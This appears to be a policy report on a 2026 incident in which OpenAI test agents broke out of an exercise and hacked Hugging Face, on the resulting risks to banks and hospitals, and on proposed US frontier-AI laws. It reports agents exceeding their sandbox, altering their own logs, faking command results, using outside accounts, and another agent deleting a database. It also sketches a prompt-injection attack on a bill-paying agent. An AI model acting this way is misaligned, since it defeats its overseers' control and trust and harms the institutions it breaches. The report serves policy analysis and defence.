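OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Stronger sandboxes alone may therefore not be enough. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called relying on them a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), because agents with the same tendencies in six months will be much better at finding holes. She wants common rules, enforced uniformly. OpenAI says it has tightened its sandboxes and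 internet restrictions, spent more computing power on monitoring chains of thought, and set stricter alignment requirements. No outsider has yet reported on whether these changes work.

The outside inquiry was independent but narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and looked almost entirely at one week in July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the company's own report was accurate. They relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Cotra said the team did not think that agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, though the fakes the investigators saw were tests that were easy to spot. The inquiry is good evidence of how these agents behaved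 that week, but it cannot show how often other models do the same.

Other developers' disclosures suggest that OpenAI's case was not unique. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. Anthropic's models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests, according to an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from several of the big developers escaping from tests, fabricating results or working against their users (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). That count includes both minor cheating and serious break-ins, and nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

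### Whether a bank or hospital could be next

Forlini said another such breach would be much worse if it hit an institution such as a bank or a hospital. For that to happen, something in an agent's task would have to lead it to the institution's systems, and it would have to get in. The people responsible would then have to miss the intrusion or react too slowly, and the agent's actions would have to interrupt a service.

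Access is the most plausible of these. The agents entered Hugging Face using credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and software flaws that nobody had yet reported. Banks and hospitals also have exposed credentials and flawed software. But Hugging Face was an easier target than most because its servers process datasets that anyone can upload. Few hospital systems accept files so freely.

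The agents went to Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold information about the test, which a county hospital would not have. However, they also used services that had no connection with ExploitGym. OpenAI found that they had logged in to four accounts at four other online services, and had used one to relay traffic and another to store data. Some of the agents that joined the main attack wrote that they were after shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could therefore end up on a hospital's server just because the server was useful. Agents doing ordinary work might have a more direct reason to target such an institution. For instance, an agent told by a billing company to collect overdue payments could try to get past an insurer's login page. Both examples are hypothetical.

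The strongest evidence is for the risk that an institution fails to notice what AI agents are doing. OpenAI is one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world, yet its agents used the message board for two months before it stopped the tests. Hugging Face did better, using AI software that sorts security alerts and connects related ones, but the intruders still moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A rural hospital is unlikely to be as well equipped to detect such activity as either company.

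There is much less evidence of harm to services. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The clearest outage was at OpenAI on July 4, when the agents sent so much traffic to the software store that it stopped working. Nothing suggests they meant to do that, but old hospital equipment could fail under a similar load.

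Agents with legitimate access have also caused damage. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that an agent from the coding company Cursor deleted a company's database in 2026 despite rules against destructive actions. Responding to an intrusion can also stop a service, as it did at Change Healthcare. A hospital that found an unknown agent in its records system might have to take that system offline.

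Each of these things has happened somewhere, but a case that combines them at a bank or hospital remains a projection. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cites sources who said that, as of late November, American banks had not been affected by incidents like the one at Hugging Face. That claim covers agents that escaped from their developers, but not criminals who use AI or agents that customers themselves let in.

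### Agents in customers' accounts

On October 22, Axios reported that large American banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that in most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. Her unnamed sources also described agents that phoned call centers or seemed to act without instructions from the user. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed a given action. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, although it had begun to block outside agents.

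David Sacks, a technology investor, objected to the story, saying that most of the activity was customers sharing their logins and was "in no way" a cyberattack. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, and neither the Reuters nor the Axios report confirmed that any customer had lost money (Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*). The sources for the more alarming claims are anonymous, and an agent that appears to act alone may be following an instruction the bank can't see. The logins therefore seem established, but the claims that agents acted on their own are unconfirmed.

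Agents that log in as the customer are a problem even when the customer approves. To the bank, an agent with the customer's password looks like the customer. It has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record (National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*), so the bank may be unable to tell afterward whether a person or a program sent a payment. In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud-prevention software, 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, against an average of about 40% across industries (American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*). Darwinium has a commercial interest in the problem, so its survey suggests that banks are struggling but may not accurately measure how many.

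Criminals could exploit this through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a customer might let an agent pay the household bills and read email. A thief then sends an invoice with a hidden line telling the agent to transfer the balance elsewhere. If the agent follows the instruction, the bank sees a valid login followed by an ordinary transfer. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warned that a successful attack could leave an account "cleaned out by the fraudster." It said that models' resistance to such attacks was "not nearly good enough" and that agents should not yet have access to accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Many security researchers share this technical concern, but banks also have a business reason to keep other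 companies' assistants away from their customers.

In one week in October, after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, several institutions tightened their rules on AI agents. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab refused to let outside agents log in as customers. Wells Fargo allowed them at the customer's risk. Most large banks permit, or plan to permit, read-only access, which lets an approved service see a balance but not move money. Agent traffic was still small. Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocked unauthorized agents trying to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week.

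An emptied account is a disaster for a household, but it doesn't stop the bank from operating. Customers' AI agents would threaten the banking system only if a great many of them did the same thing at about the same time.

### How banks are restricting their own agents

All the major American banks run their own AI agents, in areas such as payments and wealth management. These agents already have access to the bank's systems, so they don't need a stolen password to get in. After the Hugging Face breach, several large and mid-sized banks set up teams to study how the OpenAI models had bypassed their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses, Reuters reported on November 23.

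Banks' new controls closely follow the lessons of the breach. OpenAI's agents worked for days with huge budgets, so banks are limiting how long an agent can run and how much it can do. Some of the agents tried to alter the record of their own actions, so banks are moving activity logs and passwords out of their agents' reach. Banks are also separating test systems from those that handle daily business, and studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials. One source said the breach showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent.

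The fuller text in Hindustan Times describes "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and find any processes it had started. Switching off an agent also stops its work, so a bank needs people or other software that can take over. This becomes harder to arrange as the bank hands more work to agents. One source said banks are testing backup methods for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

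Most of this account comes from a few anonymous sources, and some details come from only one. Reuters did not report how many banks had adopted each control. Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has confirmed that financial institutions spent months building AI-based defenses against rogue agents (Scripps News' *Interactive*). Neither report covers community banks or hospitals, which have less money for such work and may receive agents as a feature of software they already rent.

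### When many institutions use the same model

Institutions that share an AI provider are more likely to lose their AI systems at the same time, even if the provider's models are not dangerous. Suppose five banks each use a different provider, and each provider fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. All five banks would lose their AI systems on the same day about once in ten billion days. If they all used one provider, this would happen one day in a hundred. Each bank would have the same number of bad days on average in both cases, so it has little reason to worry about which provider other banks use. Customers and patients have more reason to worry because they may need another institution when one fails, as when an ambulance has to take a patient to a different hospital.

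Real providers are less independent than the ones in this example, since they may rent the same data centers. Banks also have backups, and an agent that drafts internal reports can be out of service for a day without much harm. The risk depends on how many institutions use a model for work they cannot postpone, and how quickly they can replace that model. Reuters found that the major banks use agents widely, but did not report whose models they run on.

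A faulty update could have the same effect as an outage. When a provider changes a model it runs on its own computers, the change can reach many customers at once, and each may discover only later that the model handles some task differently. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former official at the Comptroller's office, told Reuters that agents can behave in ways testing did not reveal. In the best-known precedent, which came from outside AI, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but so many large organizations used the product that airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

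When institutions that use the same model make similar errors, the problem is harder to notice than an outage because their systems keep running. If many banks screened payments with the same model, a trick that got past one bank's screening would probably get past the others. Prompt injection carries the same risk, since a hidden instruction that works on one customer's assistant can be sent to everyone who uses that assistant.

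Hugging Face had a small version of this problem during the July attack. Its staff wanted a frontier model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. The hosted models they tried refused because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. Several commercial products had failed a legitimate user at once and for the same reason. A hospital that planned to rely on one of them in an emergency could also have had its requests refused, and few hospitals keep a spare model ready to run.

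Agents acting for customers could also behave alike without any fault in the model. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move household savings from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1%, into products that pay 3.3% to 5%. Banks lend out those cheap deposits, and one estimate put the possible cost to them at $47 billion a year. This would reduce banks' profits, and perhaps their lending, over a long period. It would be much milder than a run, in which depositors withdraw so quickly that a bank cannot pay them.

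At a Senate hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, what should happen if agents that watch for risk all decided to withdraw money at once, causing a bank run. She promised to coordinate with bank regulators but named no specific safeguards. The danger is limited for now because some of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, do not let outside agents move money. Wells Fargo does, at the customer's own risk. If other banks do the same, a rumor about one bank could reach millions of agents in seconds, and agents built on the same model might well respond the same way.

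Regulators had identified these risks before the recent incidents. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, listed reliance on a few AI suppliers and more closely correlated markets among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability as adoption grew.

An institution can protect itself by using a second provider or, as Hugging Face advises, by keeping a tested model on its own machines. Both options cost money and need staff who can run them. A large bank can afford that, but a community bank that rents its account software may not know which model its supplier uses. Two banks with different suppliers could also depend on the same model without knowing it.

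## Which developers and models the rules would cover

Most of the federal proposals put duties on developers rather than on the banks and hospitals that rely on their models, and each needs a test for which developers it covers. Lawmakers can base that test on the computing power used to train the model, the developer's revenue and spending, what the model can do when tested, or how much harm it could cause. Setting the threshold too high would miss models that criminals already use, but lowering it too far would make university laboratories follow rules meant for companies like OpenAI.

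### Four ways to draw the line

Several bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, meaning the additions and multiplications used to train a model. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 25,000 chips would need nearly four months to reach that threshold, at a cost of about $175 million.

Computing power is a practical test because the developer knows the rough total before training begins, when it reserves the chips, and an inspector can compare its claim with purchase records and electricity bills. Models trained with more computing have also tended to be more capable. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a skill that takes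 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2028. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation) and get much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the computing. The training total also leaves out the computing a model uses while it works, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were allowed a very large amount of it.

Revenue and spending are easy to verify because companies already keep accounts. They are a good guide to which developers can afford auditors, but they don't reliably indicate danger, because a harmless chatbot can earn billions and a laboratory with no customers can build a model that breaks into networks.

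Covering models based on their tested capability comes closest to addressing what worries officials. Tests can distinguish between two models from the same company, as AISI's test on a hardened network did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and the score depends on the test conditions.

Executive Order 14409 covers a model when the NSA finds that its cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it. But developers can't tell in advance whether a model will be covered, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. The secrecy does developers little harm while the program is voluntary. If Congress made a similar test mandatory, developers would want to contest the NSA's findings, and a judge might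 have to review a threshold that the developer's own lawyers could not see. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the NSA look for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as well as cyber ones, and would have the Commerce Department write the regulations.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also uses capability to determine which models it covers. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems at Hugging Face in July, so the Act could cover existing models if a model has to meet only some of the criteria rather than all of them.

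Lawmakers ultimately care about harm, but nobody can measure a model's future harm, so the other tests serve as proxies. The FRONTIER Act uses computing and money to determine which developers have duties, and a definition of harm to determine which dangers those duties concern.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The July text of the bill on LegiScan defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is any company in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or started to train a frontier model.

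The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful attempts). If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold even though the original run alone would not. Without this rule, a developer could stay outside the bill by moving work from the original run to the later stages.

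Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer has had gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Each company repeats the calculation every month, counting spending by affiliated companies and spending on security and evaluation. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large ones would also need a safety plan and an outside auditor, and very large ones a licensed reviewer.

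The revenue figures are lower than they look because they cover three years. Fifty million dollars over 36 months is about $17 million a year, so the $1 billion spending requirement mostly determines which developers fall in the middle tier. The revenue requirement matters mainly for laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could spend all of it on a frontier model and still not count as large. It would remain in the lowest tier, where developers must publish the report only when they make a model available to others.

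A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official is also supposed to choose thresholds that match the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and to take advances in efficiency into account. If a dangerous skill comes to need a tenth of the computing, following those instructions would mean lowering the computing threshold, which only Congress could do. There is a reasonable case for the restriction, since it stops a regulator from extending its own reach and protects small companies as computing becomes cheaper. But it depends on danger staying with the largest training runs, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests otherwise.

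### How the other proposals differ

The June draft of the Great American AI Act also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, only developers with revenue above $50 million counted as frontier developers, and the draft's definitions largely matched those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft classified developers with annual revenue above $500 million as large.

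The July bill eased the rules for some established firms and tightened them for heavily funded newcomers, which may be where a sudden jump in capability comes from. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years would have needed a licensed reviewer under the June draft, but would need only an outside auditor under the July bill. A company that earns $40 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion would not have counted as large in June, but does in July because the bill added up three years of revenue and dropped the $500 million requirement.

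States have used the same computing and revenue thresholds. Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Despite this narrow coverage, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed," and the bill died in the state Senate.

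The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars rather than operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a system must have cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices. At the chip speed and rent assumed above, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, somewhat below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If rents fell by half, the same money would buy twice as many operations, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold would double without a vote in Congress.

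| Proposal | Computing used in training | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations | No requirement | LegiScan |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | LegiScan |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Same | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | LegiScan |
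| June draft, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million revenue | Future of Privacy Forum |
| June draft, large | Same | Over $500 million revenue a year | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Over 10^26 operations | At least $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Broadband Breakfast |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Broadband Breakfast |

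The kill switch bill's revenue requirement might exempt the newest models when people know least about them, because a system released this month earned nothing last year. This would happen unless regulators treated each new model as an update to an existing product. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model, even though Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in that breach. The FRONTIER Act does cover a developer's internal use of its models.

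### Which companies would fall in each tier

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Published figures support that description, although no developer has released all the information the bill's tests require. The numbers below come from estimates, press reports and company accounts, and some are two years old.

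The amount of computing used to train a model is the hardest criterion to establish. Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, which is well under the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and several times 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025. Epoch AI also judged that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. The leading American developers' current models are very probably above 10^26, but a flagship model could fall below it.

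On money, at least four companies look very large:

- OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimated that it spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and press reports put its research spending at $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025. Those 18 months come to nearly $12 billion.
- Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and it has spent far more than $10 billion on data centers since then.
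- Meta had revenue of about $165 billion in 2024 and spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025. If only a seventh of that went to developing AI, Meta would pass.
- Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was earning at a rate of $14 billion a year. Ten months at that rate would bring in over $11 billion. It has not published its development spending, but that is probably above $10 billion too.

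xAI shows why the affiliate rule matters. Press reports in 2025 had it spending about $1 billion a month, while its own sales were far below $5 billion. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, earns much more than that, and with SpaceX's revenue included xAI would be very large. However, the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary," or is controlled that way. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a subsidiary directly. It is probably a drafting slip, since California's law covers direct and indirect control alike, but the difference could decide whether a developer needs a licensed reviewer.

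DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models the FBI found most often on ARTEX installations, falls below the threshold. Its V3 model of December 2024 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek's newer models may have taken more, but the cheap Flash models that attackers favored could easily be below it too.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

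Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give help that is not publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
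- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a combination of programs if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. The bill does not define "cyberattack" or "serious injury." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold for deaths or serious injuries as "50+", but the bill requires more than 50.

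Two invented cases show how these conditions work together. In the first, a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a network of 12 hospitals. He names the target, and the agent breaks in, spreads and locks the patient records without further direction. The network is offline for a week, so ambulances drive farther and surgeons postpone operations. Investigators later link the outage to 10 deaths and 25 serious injuries. Repairs and canceled care cost $150 million.

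In the second, a large bank uses an agent built on a frontier model to release customers' payments. After an update, the agent misreads a date field, delays three million people's wages by two days and sends $1.4 billion to the wrong accounts. The bank recovers all but $60 million, and its shares lose $5 billion in value.

| Condition | Hospital network | Bank payments |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No: 35 | No |
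| More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No: $150 million, much of it lost income | Probably not: $60 million after recovery |
| Single incident | Yes | Yes |
| Help with a weapon | Possibly, if the model wrote attack software that the criminal could not have found | No |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or crime | Probably | No |
| Evading control | No | No |

The bill's sponsors had events like the hospital attack in mind, but it falls far short of both harm figures. Real attacks suggest that most would. A ransomware attack in 2021 disrupted Scripps Health, a five-hospital system in San Diego, for about four weeks and cost it about $113 million. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over six years. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance, but it suggests that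 one attack on one network would rarely kill 50 people.

But the definition concerns a foreseeable risk, so a developer has to consider more than the damage one attack did. If its model can take down 12 hospitals, it may also be able to take down a company that hundreds of hospitals depend on. Change Healthcare was such a company, and its owner put the cost of the 2024 attack at about three times the bill's dollar figure. Lawyers could still argue about how much of that total counts, because much of it was lost business and emergency spending, and the bill does not make clear whether those are a "loss of property."

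The words "single incident" could matter more than either number. Suppose the criminal uses the same model against seven hospital networks in one week, at $150 million each. Together the attacks cost $1.05 billion and affect 245 people, which exceeds both figures, but only if a court treats them as one campaign rather than seven incidents. AI agents make this question more urgent because they let one attacker hit many targets. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, had no single-incident requirement. The July bill added one, which makes a string of mid-sized attacks easier to leave out of a safety plan.

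Human oversight is also open to dispute in the hospital case. The criminal chose the target but approved none of the steps, which looks like an attack without meaningful oversight. A developer could reply that the man who gave the order was in charge throughout. That argument would be stronger if he had checked the agent's work every hour, even though the patients would be no better off.

The bank's failure falls outside the definition for a different reason. The model did none of the three things on the list, so the loss would not have counted even if the bank had never recovered the $1.4 billion. The model didn't attack anything or help anyone build a weapon. Its mistaken transfer wasn't theft, which generally requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. The agent stayed within its permissions, so it evaded nobody's control. The $5 billion fall in the share price doesn't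 count either. But if the agent had reached a daily limit and found a way around it to finish the job, the bank could argue that the agent had evaded a user's control, which could alter the result.

Leaving out ordinary malfunctions is defensible, because any software can fail and bank examiners already have authority over how a bank runs its payment systems. A frontier safety law that covered every costly error would also cover much routine computing. But the exclusion means the FRONTIER Act would not require a developer to plan for a faulty update that stopped payments at many banks at once, however large the losses.

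Anthropic's draft bill is narrower still. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on a Politico report, the bill uses the same two harm figures as a condition for blocking a model. But the risk must also be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, theft and extortion. The hospital attack could qualify if it were large enough, but the bank's failure could not. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

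Trahan's rewrite may change some of these terms. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These duties would add a capability test to a bill that has relied on computing and money. The full text had not been published as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

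### Small models and modified ones

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still be dangerous. A developer could take a modest general model and train it further on code that exploits software flaws, using perhaps 10^25 operations in total. A highly specialized model might be exempt at any size. If a company trained one only on attack code or viral genetic sequences, it could argue that the model had not learned from a broad set of data and was therefore not a foundation model. The NSA's capability test would be better at catching such a model, but only if its developer came forward or the government already knew where to look.

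Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers, creates a similar gap. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing that goes into a model and its later modifications, but does not mention the computing behind a larger model that produced the training examples. If a developer spent 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on a small one distilled from it, only the large model would be over the threshold. The bill does take distillation into account in emergency orders. An order against a model would also reach later models trained substantially on its outputs, but this rule applies only after the Commerce Secretary has issued an order.

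It is unclear whether the rules cover companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it on its own records with a tiny fraction of that. The finished model exceeds the computing threshold because the original training run counts. Whether the bank is now a frontier developer depends on how one reads the definition, which covers a company that "has trained" a frontier model with that much computing. On the narrower reading, the bank is not a frontier developer because it did not use that much computing itself.

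The wider reading would have strange results. Fine-tuning one downloaded model could make JPMorgan Chase a large frontier developer, which would need a safety plan and an annual audit. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in 2025 that the bank spends about $2 billion a year on AI. If more than half of that counted as development, the bank would pass $1 billion in a year, and its revenue is far above $50 million. A small hospital software company that fine-tuned a downloaded model would fall into the lowest tier and have to file public reports and incident reports. The sponsors probably intended the narrower reading, but it would let a company remove a model's safeguards without becoming a frontier developer.

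### Open-weight and foreign models

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, and publishing the weights of a previously private model can also count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. Developers must meet these duties before or at the time of release. An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it usually wouldn't cover a stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier. Rules for developers can therefore do little about an open-weight model after its weights are published.

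The FRONTIER Act covers any company in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese developer that sold access to American customers and passed 10^26 operations would have to file the same reports as OpenAI. Critics often object that American rules bind only American companies. That is wrong about the Act's text, but the objection is much stronger in practice, because a developer with no American office or bank account could ignore a fine, and a court in Washington could not easily inspect its computers.

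Other measures deal with parts of this problem. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1 with Representative Nick LaLota, would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. It would not apply to private hospitals' software or criminals' laptops. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad, as Lau and colleagues report. The rule could make it harder for those developers to reach 10^26 operations, but it would not affect models that already exist or that need less computing.

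The strength of the objection depends on the attack. It is close to decisive for the intrusions that the FBI and CISA described this autumn, because cheap models with weak safeguards were enough. It is weaker for the newest capabilities, because open-weight models still trail the best American ones by some months. A rule that kept a dangerous capability from criminals for those months would help if hospitals and their suppliers used the time to install patches. Some attackers also steal keys to American models even though Chinese ones are free, which suggests that the difference in quality still matters to them. If the gap closes, that benefit will mostly disappear, but American developers will still pay for compliance.

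## Government testing before a model is released

Once a rule covers a model, officials can ask to test it before customers use it. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to allow such tests, and three bills in Congress would require them to cooperate. These measures differ mainly in whether the government could hold back a model that worried its testers.

### The steps of a review

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model. It must first tell the government that the model exists, learn whether the rules cover it, and then give government testers access. The testers can send requests to the developer's computers, as a customer would, or run the model on their own machines using a copy of its weights. Having the weights lets them remove safeguards, train the model further and work on a classified network where the developer can't watch. But the copy also gives spies a second place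 to steal the model from.

The testers then find out what harm the model can do. To test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, they could use simulated networks like AISI's. They report their findings to the developer, which may train the model to refuse certain requests, add a filter that blocks them, or limit the riskiest abilities to customers it has vetted. A careful tester would then spend more time trying to get around the fix.

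The testers may not finish by June 30. If the developer can release the model anyway, a slow agency protects nobody, but if it has to wait, the agency can delay any model indefinitely. A law that sets a deadline therefore also has to specify whether the developer can release the model if the government misses it.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3(a) of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and a threshold above which the order covers a model. The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting the head of CISA, the National Cyber Director and other officials.

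Under Section 3(b), developers may choose to ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before those partners get it, so a developer that offered only three days would still fit the order's wording. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners, which might be security companies or operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model first.

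Section 3(c) prevents anyone from using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The order has no rules on fixing faults or on late reviews, because a release never depends on the result.

An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft was voluntary but gave the government 90 days. According to Lennett's (2026) *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pressed Trump overnight to drop the draft after the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. The May 21 signing was canceled. One objection was reportedly that the draft was "just something doomers wanted," meaning people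 who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

The May draft already contained the clause against licensing, so Hassett's promise two weeks earlier to treat models like new drugs did not match the text Trump was about to sign. The most important change in the June version was the cut from 90 days to 30, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) called a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

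Sacks then supported the order. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes a post in which he called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations for a release. He added that the order meant calendar days, not business days, and that it covered only models with a large jump in cyber capability, which would exclude routine updates. The order does not mention updates.

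Software companies liked the order. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach," according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that an open-ended order would give officials more ways to control AI, including what models may say.

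### How officials have used it

Voluntary testing began before the order. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but these ended all public access to the models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. It said the government had requested the limit, and Altman called this "bad news." On July 8 Axios reported that the administration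 had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

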